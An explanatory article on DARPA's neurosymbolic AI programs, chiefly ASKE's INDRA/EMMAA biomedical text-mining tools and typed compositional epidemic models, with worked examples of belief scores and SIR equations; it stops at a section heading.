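# DARPA's Neurosymbolic AI Programs: ASKE, KAIROS and ANSR

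## What DARPA hoped symbols would add to machine learning

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines two older ways of building AI: neural networks, which learn from examples, and symbolic reasoning, which works through human-readable facts and rules. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense's research agency, opened three programs between 2018 and 2022 that joined the two. Teams in the first, ASKE, extracted scientific models from papers and computer code. Teams in KAIROS built software to recognize patterns of events in news and other media, and teams in ANSR worked on autonomous drones that would come with evidence of their safety. DARPA also funded a larger successor to ASKE, called ASKEM, and opened another program, CLARA, in 2026. In all of them, the agency hoped that explicit symbols would supply something learned models lack, but what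 it wanted symbols to add differed a good deal between programs.

### Neural models and symbolic reasoning

A neural model is a system whose behavior depends on numerical weights learned from data. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) gives the usual formula for a single unit of a neural network: a = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b). The unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training starts from random weights. The training program compares the network's answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A network can learn to recognize a handwritten 3, for example, without anyone writing down what a 3 looks like. What it learns about the shape is spread over its weights,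 so a person who inspects them cannot easily tell why it gave a particular answer.

Symbolic reasoning is computation over explicit statements, rules, graphs or programs that a person can read. Experts put facts and rules into a knowledge base, and a reasoning engine applies the rules to the facts. John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, used the American tax software TurboTax as his example in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to a taxpayer's figures. A taxpayer who doubts the result can, in principle, trace it step by step.

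Launchbury illustrated the weakness of neural models with a photograph of a panda. An engineer studied how an image classifier made its calculations, then added a distortion to the picture that humans couldn't see. The classifier labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. Launchbury called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In its solicitation *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA wrote that learned models generalize poorly and are hard to interpret, and that retraining is the only way to fix a defect found in testing, with no guarantee that it will work.

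DARPA also argued there that industry could not keep making models larger, because of the computing power and data they consume. That prediction has held up poorly. Three years later, Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* still described a field dominated by models trained on ever larger datasets. DARPA's narrower point, that military users often have little data and limited access to cloud computing, does not depend on the prediction.

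Symbolic methods have different weaknesses. In 2004 DARPA challenged teams to send self-driving vehicles 150 miles across the desert of California and Nevada. None got further than eight miles, in part because their vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. Five finished the course a year later, and Launchbury credits machine learning, though the teams had also had another year of engineering. In testimony to the US Senate on DARPA's behalf, Highnam (2019) said that the cost and time of writing rules by hand limit where symbolic systems can work. Cyc, the best-known attempt to write down common sense, is a knowledge base with millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules, but DARPA still judged it inadequate for many real-world tasks.

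Adding two handwritten digits is a simple example of how a neural network and written rules can be combined. The program receives a picture of each digit and must return their sum. Rules for addition aren't enough, because the inputs are pixels rather than numbers. A neural network alone could learn the task from many pairs of pictures labeled with their sums, but it would have to learn addition from the examples, and nobody could point to where it stores the rule. In a hybrid, the network only reads the digits. It gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9 for each picture, and a written rule does the adding.

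Suppose the network gives the first picture a 0.9 chance of being a 3 and a 0.1 chance of being an 8, and the second a 0.8 chance of being a 5 and a 0.2 chance of being a 6. The rule then assigns a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to a total of 8, 0.18 to 9, 0.08 to 13 and 0.02 to 14, so the program outputs 8.

The network and the rules can also learn together. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, cites DeepProbLog, which uses a single measure of error for both and passes corrections back through the rules to adjust the network's weights. In the digit problem, the correct totals can therefore be enough to train the network to read individual digits without labels for them.

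The addition rule works for every pair of digits, including pairs that never came up in training, and anyone can check it. But it adds whatever digits the network gives it. If the network mistakes the 3 for an 8, the program correctly adds 8 and 5 and returns 13. The symbols confine the unreliable part to reading the digits, but they don't fix it. Their value depends on how much of a task rules can handle, and much of flying a drone through a city is left to the network.

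Hagos and Rawat write the general form of a hybrid system as y = g(f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), z), where z is a rule or other outside knowledge and g is the function that combines it with the network's output. They add that g can vary widely, which is why systems with little in common are all called neurosymbolic.

### The three waves

DARPA officials justified combining symbols with machine learning by citing a short history of AI in three "waves", which Launchbury set out. According to *The Trajectory of AI*, published by Galois, the company he founded, he began speaking of the waves in 2015, partly to put his office's research portfolio into context. Highnam's *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) dated the first wave, handcrafted knowledge, from the 1960s to the 1980s and the second, machine learning, from the 1990s onward. It described the third, "contextual reasoning", as only emerging.

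In Launchbury's account, third-wave systems would build models that explain how things in the world work, and would reason with those models. When a second-wave classifier labels a picture as a cat, the only available explanation is that "cat" had the highest probability. A third-wave system's explanation would include the ears, paws and fur. Launchbury also expected such systems to need far less data. A neural model may need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to learn to read handwriting, but a program with a model of how the hand moves to form each digit might need only one or two. He wrote that the first two waves would not be sufficient by themselves and that "we see the need to bring them together."

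In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign to develop the third wave of AI, with more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs (DARPA, 2018).

The waves are a research manager's sketch, and they don't establish that AI needs hand-written symbols. Even if AI needs models of context, people might not have to write those models in symbols, since a network might learn them. DARPA was more careful in the ANSR solicitation, where it hypothesized that hybrid systems that reason with symbols at scale "will deliver robust inference", cope with new situations and provide evidence for trust.

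DARPA cited two early results as grounds for confidence. In one, a hybrid system learned to control a vehicle through small, readable programs and avoided crashes in a new environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a neural network's estimates of how objects were positioned in a scene, and in several cases accuracy was 30 to 40% higher than that of the system used for comparison. Both results came from specific applications that were much narrower than a mission.

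### How a DARPA program runs

A DARPA program starts with a solicitation, a public document that describes a problem, divides the work into technical areas, and sets phases and targets. Universities and companies send in proposals, and DARPA funds several teams, which it calls performers. Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project* reported that Uncharted Software won a $19.3 million ASKEM contract for which the Pentagon had received 29 offers. DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021) divided the work into two 21-month phases, with the second an option that depended on technical progress and available funds.

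DARPA planned ANSR in three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months and split the work into hybrid algorithms, methods of assurance, a drone platform for demonstrations, and evaluation. The evaluator was to act as a red team, attacking the other teams' claims to find where they fail. HigherGov's contract record *HR001122D0001-HR001123F0015* shows a test-and-evaluation order for ANSR at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Budget figures that Forecast International collected in 2025 put the program at about $47 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2026.

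ASKE was much smaller. It was part of AI Exploration, which funds quick tests of whether an idea is feasible. DARPA's call, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018), offered each project at most $1 million: up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and up to $700,000 for a year of further work. It named no separate evaluator. Teams had to measure the accuracy and robustness of their own tools and run their own comparisons with rival methods, so ASKE's figures deserve more caution than figures from a red team. The numbers in solicitations are targets and show only what DARPA wanted.

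The five programs opened in this order:

- August 2018: ASKE (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction), planned to last about 18 months.
- January 2019: KAIROS (Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas), now complete.
- December 2021: ASKEM (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling). DARPA (2022) announced the teams the following September.
- June 2022: ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), with January 2023 as the planning date for the start of work.
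- February 2026: CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), meant to produce AI whose answers come with logical proofs. DARPA (2026) later moved the deadline for proposals to 17 April and the expected start to 22 June.

### What the symbols were for

In ASKE, the symbols were the variables, equations, parameters and causal relations in scientific models. DARPA complained that scientists bury these in computer code. Few scientists are expert software engineers, so the code is prone to errors and hard to check or update, and it carries the limits and biases of whoever wrote it. The agency wanted software that could extract a model from code and papers, compare it with other models, revise it, run it again and explain it to a person.

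The COVID-19 pandemic strengthened the argument. In the ASKEM solicitation, DARPA wrote that dozens of simulators had appeared with opaque designs and little consideration of whether they were fit for prediction. It promised "traceability across knowledge sources, model assumptions, and model fitness", so that an expert could follow a model's assumption back to its source. Traceability makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them, because a wrong number can have a fully documented source.

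KAIROS relied on schemas, which are reusable patterns of the steps, participants and order that make up a type of event, such as a disease outbreak. According to DARPA's *KAIROS* page, systems with handwritten schemas had failed to scale when matched against real-world data, and machine learning needed too many hand-annotated examples. KAIROS teams would therefore develop automated ways to learn schemas from large amounts of data, then use them to find important events across languages and media. DARPA justified the program on the grounds that no analyst could keep up with the volume of data, but readable schemas might also help analysts check the output.

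ANSR was the only one of the three programs in which DARPA made trustworthiness the stated aim. An earlier program, Assured Autonomy, had already produced monitors that detect when a learned component strays from its expected behavior and switch the vehicle to a safe fallback. This keeps the vehicle safe, but if the learned component is brittle, the fallback takes over so often that the mission fails. DARPA wanted a component that would trigger the fallback less often. The agency called a system trustworthy if the system met three conditions.

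1. It is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations". Performance has to hold up when the surroundings change in plausible ways, such as different kinds of vehicles moving differently through a scene, and also when an opponent tampers with the input, as in the panda picture.
2. It has the support of an assurance framework that creates and analyzes varied evidence about safety and risk. Assurance here means evidence and argument that a system will stay within stated limits. The evidence may include mathematical proofs, simulations and tests, tied together in an argument that developers have found the main hazards and dealt with their causes.
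3. It is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness". A specification is a written statement of what the system must do or must never do, for instance that a drone never collides with a building. Fitness is the vaguer term, and amounts roughly to how well the system does its job.

The third condition is the hardest to apply to the neural half of a hybrid. In the digit problem, the specification for addition takes one line, and it is easy to prove that the rule meets it. No one can write a matching specification for reading the digits, because no one can state exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a 3. Proofs about a hybrid therefore tend to assume that the network has read its input correctly, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

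DARPA conceded in the same solicitation that trustworthiness is "challenging to quantify". To measure it, the agency combined the three conditions into two: acceptable performance when events depart from the plan, and behavior made transparent and predictable by assurance arguments and evidence. The three-condition version is the better standard because it separates properties that a system can have one without another. For example, a system can withstand every red-team test even though no one has an argument for why it will withstand the next one.

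The definition sets a higher standard than DARPA promised for ASKE and KAIROS. A tool that lets an epidemiologist extend a model in a fraction of the usual time achieves ASKE's purpose even if no one has tested it against an adversary, so it shouldn't be faulted for not addressing the second and third conditions. Even a hybrid that met all three conditions would have to outperform a purely neural baseline on the same test to show that the symbols were responsible. DARPA included comparisons with the best existing systems in ANSR's evaluation.

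## ASKE in biology: models that read papers and update themselves

DARPA announced ASKE on 17 August 2018, according to Cebul in the defense news site C4ISRNET. Teams had a month to write proposals, and the winners had at most 18 months to finish the work. DARPA divided the call into two technical areas, curation and inference. Curation teams would build models from scientific code and papers and keep them up to date. Inference teams would write software that uses a model to answer scientists' questions, such as what will happen next or what would have happened if some quantity had been different. One use DARPA had in mind was automatically verifying published results.

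While some teams recovered models from equations and old computer code, a group at Harvard Medical School worked from the sentences in biology papers. In *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction*, their summary of the project, Bachman and Gyori describe the problem that 3,000 biomedical articles appear every day, far more than anyone can read. The group's system, EMMAA (the Ecosystem of Machine-maintained Models with Automated Analysis), reads new articles, adds what it finds to a set of models, and checks whether each updated model can explain a list of experimental observations.

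EMMAA runs on INDRA (Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler), an earlier program from the same group. In *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*, Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017) used INDRA to turn simple English descriptions into models a computer can run. A biologist could type that active ATM activates p53 and that active p53 transcribes MDM2, and INDRA would produce equations for how these molecules change over time. Published papers are much harder to process, because their authors hedge, use several names for the same protein, and describe ideas that turned out to be wrong.

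### From sentences to statements

In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining and curated databases* (2023), Bachman, Gyori and Sorger ran INDRA on 567,507 articles about the functions of human genes. For about two thirds of the articles, they had only the abstract. Six reading programs processed the text. Such programs typically parse a sentence's grammar, find gene and protein names, match each name to an entry in a standard catalog, and look for a relation between the genes or proteins.

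The sentence "MEK phosphorylates ERK" becomes a statement with a type, Phosphorylation, and two participants, MEK and ERK. Phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein, and cells use it to switch proteins on and off. INDRA stores the original sentence and the paper's identifier with the statement. The six programs produced about 5.9 million raw statements, and Bachman and colleagues added about 730,000 more from structured sources, mainly databases of biological pathways.

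INDRA then drops hypotheses, such as sentences that begin "we tested whether", and corrects names. "ER", for example, can mean endoplasmic reticulum, estrogen receptor or emergency room. Several of the reading programs pick the same meaning every time, so INDRA uses machine-learned models to choose a meaning from the surrounding text. A hand-made table of about 3,500 entries fixes other names that the programs often get wrong. After these corrections, 38% of the statements still had a participant that matched nothing in any catalog, often a vague word such as "activity" or "growth", and INDRA discarded them. About 2.9 million statements remained after this and several other filters, one of which kept only human genes.

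Many of the remaining statements were duplicates. INDRA merges two statements when their type, participants and details all match, and it keeps the supporting sentences from both. This left about 900,000 unique statements. A single sentence or database entry supports 63% of them, while the statement that TP53 binds MDM2 has 2,494 mentions.

INDRA also links statements that describe the same process in more or less detail. "MAP2K1 phosphorylates MAPK1 on T185" specifies one member of the MEK family, one member of the ERK family and the exact site, so INDRA also counts it as evidence for "MEK phosphorylates ERK". The general statement doesn't count as evidence for the specific one because it doesn't identify a member of either family.

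INDRA is close to the symbolic end of neurosymbolic AI. Machine learning helps it choose between possible meanings and, optionally, estimate how reliable a statement is. Most of the other steps apply explicit rules to statements that a biologist can read.

### The belief score

INDRA gives every statement a belief score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the reading programs extracted it correctly. The score allows for two kinds of error. A random error is a one-off slip, so the more sentences a program has found for a statement, the less likely it is that every one of them is a slip. A systematic error is a mistake that the program makes each time it meets the same name or wording, and further sentences don't help. INDRA's source code combines the two as follows:

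belief = 1 − Πₛ (systₛ + randₛ^nₛ)

Here s is a source (a reading program or database), systₛ and randₛ are its error rates, and nₛ is the number of mentions it found. Π means multiplying the brackets for all the sources together.

An older release of INDRA set the default random error at 0.3 and the systematic error at 0.05 for three reading programs, Reach, Sparser and TRIPS. With those values, one mention from one program gives a statement a score of 1 − (0.05 + 0.3) = 0.65. Two mentions give 0.86, and three give 1 − (0.05 + 0.027) = 0.923. A single program cannot raise the score above 0.95, however many sentences it finds.

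A mention from a second program raises the score more than a second mention from the same program. One mention each from two programs gives 1 − 0.35² = 0.88, and one each from three programs gives 0.957, which is higher than a single program could reach with a thousand mentions. The older defaults set both error rates at 0.01 for BioGRID, a database of protein interactions that human experts maintain, so a single BioGRID entry scores 0.98.

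INDRA calculates a separate score for sentences that deny a statement, and multiplies the positive score by one minus this negative score. If one program finds three sentences for a statement and one against it, the score falls from 0.923 to 0.923 × 0.35 = 0.32. Bachman and colleagues gave a slightly different formula in which random error applies only when there is no systematic error. This changes the score to 0.665 for one mention and 0.924 for three.

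### How often the statements are right

Bachman and Gyori checked 1,800 statements by hand against about 5,700 mentions in the original papers. They counted a statement as correct if at least one of its mentions supported it. They were evaluating their own tool, but they published all their judgments. The table shows how many statements they judged correct, by reading program and by the number of mentions that program had found. It covers only statements for which they had checked every such mention.

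| Reading program | 1 mention | 3 mentions | 10 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 57 of 119 (48%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Sparser | 9 of 25 (36%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| MedScan | 63 of 96 (66%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| RLIMS-P | 87 of 109 (80%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| TRIPS | 158 of 199 (79%) | 28 of 29 (97%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Belief score at the older defaults | 65% | 92% | 95% |

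The older defaults overestimate the reliability of Reach, whose single-mention statements were right less than half the time, and underestimate that of TRIPS. Some of the difference between programs probably reflects the difficulty of their tasks, since RLIMS-P extracts only phosphorylation and TRIPS read only abstracts that mentioned genes in one cancer pathway.

INDRA can also calculate a program's random error from counts of its right and wrong extractions. For Reach, the counts for single mentions raise that error from 0.3 to about 0.47. The score for one mention then matches the observed 0.48 by construction, but the score for three mentions is still too high, at 0.85 against an observed 0.69. The calculation keeps the systematic error at 0.05. Reach's results at ten mentions suggest a figure closer to 0.17, though that estimate is based on only 24 statements.

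Sparser's errors could be systematic. For example, it extracted the statement that the protein MAOA binds the protein MAOB from ten different papers. All ten were about a statistical association between the two, and Sparser took "association" to mean physical binding.

About 73% of the hand-checked statements were correct, but the figure for the whole collection is probably lower. Bachman and Gyori deliberately sampled many statements with a lot of mentions. Statements that only one reading program extracted make up 35% of their sample and 81% of the full collection.

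With enough hand-checked examples, a learned model can beat the formula. Bachman and colleagues trained several standard classifiers on the checked statements and measured how well each ranked correct statements above incorrect ones. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.73 here for a random one. The belief formula did better than any of the classifiers when they used only the numbers of mentions. The classifiers overtook it once they also used features such as the type of statement, the number of papers and the length of the sentences. The best, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), also used evidence from more detailed statements and from databases, and reached 0.942.

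Agreement between programs was better evidence that a statement was correct than repeated extraction by one program. Statements that only Reach had found were more accurate with two mentions than with one, but accuracy hardly changed with further mentions. The formula exaggerates the value of agreement because it multiplies the programs' error rates as if their mistakes were independent, an assumption that Bachman and colleagues acknowledged is false. One paper contained the words "our preliminary attempts have not identified direct phosphorylation of PPARγ by MST2", but three programs extracted the claim that MST2 does phosphorylate PPARγ. With the older defaults, one such misreading from each of three programs would give a false statement a score of 0.957.

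None of these reading programs is a large language model, so their accuracy figures don't apply to one. The formula could include a language model as another source, since it needs only two error rates. Someone would have to measure those rates on hand-checked text and retest the independence assumption, because language models with similar training data may well misread a sentence in the same way.

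The collection is useful despite its many errors. Bachman and colleagues compared INDRA's protein interactions with those in BioGRID and found about 101,000 that the database lacked. They estimated that at least 28,600 of these were correct, enough to add 6% to BioGRID's human interactions. The scores can help curators decide which to check first, since about six in seven of the roughly 2,200 that scored above 0.9 were expected to be correct, compared with 29% of those between 0.4 and 0.5.

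Bachman and colleagues also tried INDRA on the Cancer Dependency Map, a dataset that records how more than 700 cancer cell lines respond when researchers disable individual genes. Two genes whose loss has similar effects across many cell lines often work together. Using a network of all INDRA's statements, they found an explanation for 22% of the strongest such pairs, compared with 11% when they left out the statements that came only from text mining. They didn't check by hand how many of the additional explanations were right.

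### Models that retest themselves

EMMAA turns INDRA's statements into models, which are causal networks whose arrows run from cause to effect. Each model covers a subject, such as melanoma or the Ras pathway, a chain of signals inside cells that plays a large part in cancer. Every day, EMMAA collects new papers on the subject, runs them through the steps above and updates the model. It then reruns its tests, which are usually experimental findings, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a protein. The model passes if EMMAA can find a chain of arrows from the drug to that effect.

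A scientist can register a question with EMMAA and receive an email when a new paper changes the answer. EMMAA's *ASKE Month 7 Milestone Report* describes the aim as "push science", in which the consequences of a discovery reach the researchers it affects without a search. The team also hoped to flag reported mechanisms that no earlier observation supports.

EMMAA's *ASKE Month 15 Milestone Report* gives pass rates for a reversed version of the test. The team turned machine-read statements into tests and applied them to a model of the Ras pathway that experts had built by hand, rather than checking a machine-built model against findings that people had selected. The hand-built model passed 100 of 182 tests (55%) from the BEL Large Corpus, an existing collection of structured biological statements. It passed 120 of 730 tests (16%) from EMMAA's own Ras model and 6 of 86 (7%) from its melanoma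 model.

These percentages don't measure the accuracy of either side. The team examined a handful of the failures. Some came from minor technical mismatches, some from real gaps in the hand-built model, and others from reading errors. For example, EMMAA derived the test "PTEN ubiquitinates PTEN" from three sentences, all of them misread. (To ubiquitinate a protein is to attach a small marker protein to it.) If a single program had made all three mistakes, the default belief score would have been 0.92. The team didn't count how many of the failures had each cause.

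Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Adding an arrow to a network can create a new chain but can't break an existing one, so adding statements to a model will tend to make it pass more tests whether or not the statements are true. Bachman and colleagues were aware of this problem, and in their work on the Cancer Dependency Map they did not count chains of several steps as explanations, because the steps might be unrelated events that happen to share a protein.

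EMMAA can also answer questions about timing by running a simulation. If a user asks whether the level of active ERK is transient, EMMAA converts the question into a logical formula (the level starts low, later becomes high, then returns to low and stays there) and checks a simulated run against it. The answer is explicit and repeatable, but it depends on numbers such as reaction rates, which papers often leave out. In 2023, Bachman and colleagues wrote that building a model for simulation still generally took manual work. Only the networks of cause and effect were built fully automatically.

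### COVID-19 and the drug candidates

ASKE's 18 months were nearly over when the pandemic began. The Harvard team set up a COVID-19 model, which they described in EMMAA's *ASKE Month 18 Milestone Report*. The model drew on CORD-19, a public collection of coronavirus papers, and took in new papers, which were appearing at about 500 a day. DARPA then extended the project, and EMMAA's *ASKE Reports* include updates up to the extension's twelfth month. By the sixth month, the model was based on about 100,000 papers, according to EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 6 Milestone Report*.

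The new subject was difficult for Reach because it recognized only human proteins by default, and different viruses have proteins with the same names. The team extended the list of names and used the subject headings librarians assign to each paper to decide which virus a name belonged to.

The team tested the model with drugs that had already inhibited the virus in experiments, such as a form of the cancer drug imatinib, to see whether it could find a mechanism that could explain the effect. A model can do this without being able to predict which untested drugs will work.

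DARPA made a stronger claim in the announcement *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021). It reported that Harvard researchers had used ASKE tools to produce lists of candidate drugs and gene targets for laboratory experiments, with "positive early results" for vitamin D and for MDL-28170, a research compound. DARPA gave no data and didn't describe the experiments, the doses or the size of the effect. It also didn't say how many candidates were on the lists, which matters because two successes out of five would be much stronger evidence for the tools than two out of several hundred.

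Vitamin D's place on a list is also weak evidence for the method. Scientists have written about it for decades, so a network built from papers probably contains many chains that run through it. A fair test would have compared the model's choices with drugs that experts picked without it, using the same experiments for both, but DARPA reported no such test. It also cited no trial in patients for either compound, and many substances that stop a virus in the laboratory don't help patients. The claim is therefore not evidence that the ASKE tools found a treatment.

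### Tracing a claim to its sentence

The best-supported benefit of INDRA and EMMAA is that a person can trace a claim to its source. Anyone who doubts an arrow in a model can read and judge the sentences behind it. INDRA can also find supporting text for entries in human-made databases. One database recorded that the protein RCHY1 ubiquitinates the protein TP73 and cited a paper, but no specific passage. INDRA matched that entry to four sentences in two more recent papers.

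Explicit statements are also easy to correct. A user who finds a wrong statement can mark it as incorrect, and EMMAA leaves it out of the model unless someone has marked one of its mentions as correct. This requires no retraining, which DARPA later described as the only way to fix a defect in a learned model. EMMAA can also rank statements by how many test results depend on them, so curators can start with the errors that would matter most. Even so, Bachman and Gyori's 1,800 hand-checked statements are about 0.2% of the 900,000 in the collection, and most of the rest have a score but have not been checked by a person.

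The belief score doesn't measure whether the papers themselves are correct. A program can extract a sentence perfectly from a study that nobody can reproduce. Papers can also appear to conflict when both are right. For example, Bachman and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting that a mutated, cancer-causing form of the protein BRAF increases production of the protein MITF, while normal BRAF in pigment cells reduces it. INDRA can keep these findings apart by recording which form of BRAF each statement is about, but only if the reading program picked up that detail.

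DARPA's call asked teams to compare their tools with the best alternative methods. Bachman and colleagues compared their scoring methods with one another, and the text-mined network with hand-built databases. Neither comparison included a purely neural system, so it is unknown whether one would have made more or fewer errors than INDRA on the same papers.

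## ASKE and ASKEM: turning papers, equations and code into working models

INDRA and EMMAA worked from sentences, but a model of an epidemic or of air flowing over a wing usually exists as a description in a paper, a set of equations, and a program that solves them. *AutoMATES* (Pyarelal, Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model has to be turned into software before it is really useful. After that, the three versions can stop matching. Someone might refit a transmission rate to new data and change it from 0.25 to 0.3 in the code, while the paper still gives 0.25.

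Mulwad, Crapo and colleagues (2022) write in *Automated Creation and Human-assisted Curation of Computable Scientific Models* that the fullest version of a model is usually in its code and documentation, including assumptions and parameters people need to use it. Changing that code is slow, which matters most in an emergency. DARPA wrote in the ASKEM solicitation that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, changing a model's code, testing it and checking the results took weeks even in the best cases. Scientists' understanding of how the virus spread was changing faster than that.

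### From code to a graph

AutoMATES (Automated Model Assembly from Text, Equations, and Software), a University of Arizona project, aimed to build one representation of a model from all three sources. Suppose an epidemic program contains the line new_inf = b * s * i / n. Code-analysis software can turn this line into a small graph, with a node for each of the variables b, s, i and n, a node for the function that combines them, and a node for the result, new_inf. If a later line uses new_inf to update the number of infected people, an arrow runs from the new_inf node to that line's function. The graph of a whole program shows which quantities affect which others, and it looks much the same whatever language the programmer used.

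The graph alone doesn't explain what b means, so AutoMATES also uses the papers. If a paper defines β as the transmission rate and gives the equation for new infections as βSI/N, software can link b in the code to β in the equation and to the definition in the text. Someone who doesn't know the programming language can then find out what the variable stands for. The links also let a program check the text, equations and code against each other. If the paper gives 0.25 and the code uses 0.3, or if the code leaves out the division by N, the program can flag the mismatch, but it can't detect an error that appears in both the paper and the code.

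Pyarelal and colleagues also hoped that a common representation would let scientists combine models from different fields, which is hard when each model is a separate program with its own conventions.

The link between code and text is the weak point, because software has to infer it from clues such as variable names, comments and nearby wording. If it links b to the recovery rate by mistake, the graph's explanation will be clear but wrong. For this kind of task, Mulwad and colleagues at GE Research built a system that extracts equations from documents and concepts from code, labels the model with terms from its field, and lets an expert correct the result. They tested it on code and text from a NASA website on hypersonic aerodynamics.

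### Models made of typed parts

AutoMATES starts from a finished program and recovers its structure. *A Compositional Framework for Scientific Model Augmentation* (2019), by Micah Halter, Christine Herlihy and James Fairbanks, focuses on changing a model once its structure is explicit. According to Herlihy, their ASKE project aimed to extract parameters, functions and causal relations from epidemiology papers and code, connect them in a graph, and use the graph to combine models in new ways.

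In this approach, a model consists of parts with typed connections. A type is a label for what a connection carries, such as people or liters of water, and the software won't join parts whose labels differ. Many programming languages use types in a similar way, to stop a programmer from adding a date to a name.

*Compositional Scientific Computing with Catlab and SemanticModels* (2020) shows in a small example that joining a part that describes infection with one that describes recovery gives a standard epidemic model. Replacing the recovery part with one that also includes deaths gives a different standard model. Because both models contain the same infection part, software can work out that they differ only in what happens to people after they become infected. Reaching the same conclusion by comparing two long programs by eye could take days.

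### An epidemic model split by age

The standard model is called SIR, after its three states. S is the number of susceptible people, who can still catch the disease, I is the number infected, and R is the number who have recovered and are immune. Two transitions move people between the states. In an infection, a susceptible person meets an infected one and both end up infected. In a recovery, one infected person moves to R. A diagram of states and transitions like this is called a Petri net.

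Each transition has a rate. Infections happen at βSI/N a day, where N is the total population and β measures how quickly infected people pass on the disease, and recoveries happen at γI a day, where γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. Software can then write the equations by going through the states one at a time, adding the rates of transitions that bring people in and subtracting the rates of those that take people out:

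dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

If 10 of 1,000 people are infected, and β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, there are initially 0.3 × 990 × 10 / 1,000 = 2.97 new infections and 0.1 × 10 = 1 recovery a day.

Now split the population into young people (group 1) and old people (group 2). The three states become six: S₁, I₁, R₁, S₂, I₂ and R₂. There are two recoveries, one for each group. There are four infections, because young people can infect young or old people, and so can old people. That makes six transitions. New infections among the young happen at this rate:

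S₁ × (β₁₁ I₁/N₁ + β₁₂ I₂/N₂)

Here β₁₁ is the rate at which young people infect each other, β₁₂ is the rate at which old people infect young ones, and N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the groups. The expression appears with a minus sign in the equation for S₁ and with a plus sign in the equation for I₁. Group 2 has matching equations.

An SIR model with two age groups has six equations, which aren't difficult to write by hand. With 20 age groups, it has 60 states, 20 recoveries and 400 infections. *From Epidemic to Pandemic Modelling* (2021), which builds both versions, warns that writing the larger one by hand invites errors, and more of them if the modeler also divides people by gender. The paper uses a compressed kind of Petri net in which one pattern stands for all the repeated parts.

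*An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (2022) describes a method in which software uses types to do the splitting. The modeler supplies two small diagrams, one of the SIR model and one of the population. The population diagram contains the two age groups, the four possible kinds of contact within and between them, and, for each group, a transition in which a person's health changes but their group stays the same. Every transition has one of two types, "contact between two people" or "change in one person".

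The software combines each transition in the first diagram with every transition of the same type in the second. Infection matches the four contacts and recovery matches the two single-person changes, so the result has 4 + 2 = 6 transitions. Without types, the software would combine both SIR transitions with all six in the population diagram, and half of the 12 results would be meaningless, such as a recovery that requires a young person to meet an old one. Mathematicians call this operation a pullback. DARPA also wanted the reverse operation in ASKEM, so that a modeler could separate the spread of the virus from the geography in an epidemic model covering many regions.

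### What the types catch

The typed construction prevents several mistakes that are easy to make by hand. Nobody can recover and change age group in the same step, because the population diagram contains no such transition. The modeler can't leave out old people infecting young ones, because the software generates every combination. People can't disappear from one equation without appearing in another, because one transition produces both terms. If the modeler later adds a state to the SIR diagram, such as one for people who have caught the virus but aren't yet infectious, the software adds it to both age groups.

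Type checking doesn't catch a wrong rate. Suppose there are 600 young people, 8 of them infected, and 400 old people, 2 of them infected, with β₁₁ = 0.25 and β₁₂ = 0.05. The model gives 592 × (0.25 × 8/600 + 0.05 × 2/400) = 2.1 new infections a day among the young. If someone enters β₁₁ as 2.5, it gives 19.9. Every type still matches, and the software builds and runs the model without an error.

Software could also check that young people have as many contacts in total with old people as old people have with young ones. If the chance of infection per contact is the same in both directions, 600 × β₁₂ has to equal 400 × β₂₁, so β₂₁ should be 0.075. This check could reject a model in which someone had swapped the two rates, but it would still accept one in which both rates were ten times too high.

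Types also can't reveal a mechanism that the modeler left out. If immunity fades after six months and the diagram has no arrow from R back to S, the model is still well formed, but its long-term forecasts are wrong. Coarser types exclude fewer errors. If all three states have the type "people", the software will accept a transition straight from S to R, which is correct for vaccination but a mistake if the modeler meant recovery.

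*An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* also argues that a visible structure helps modelers notice assumptions that are unreasonably strong or that don't fit what they know about the disease. This is plausible, since a missing arrow is easier to see in a diagram than in thousands of lines of code, but it depends on how people use the diagram, which can't be determined mathematically.

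### Local hospitals and claims of speed

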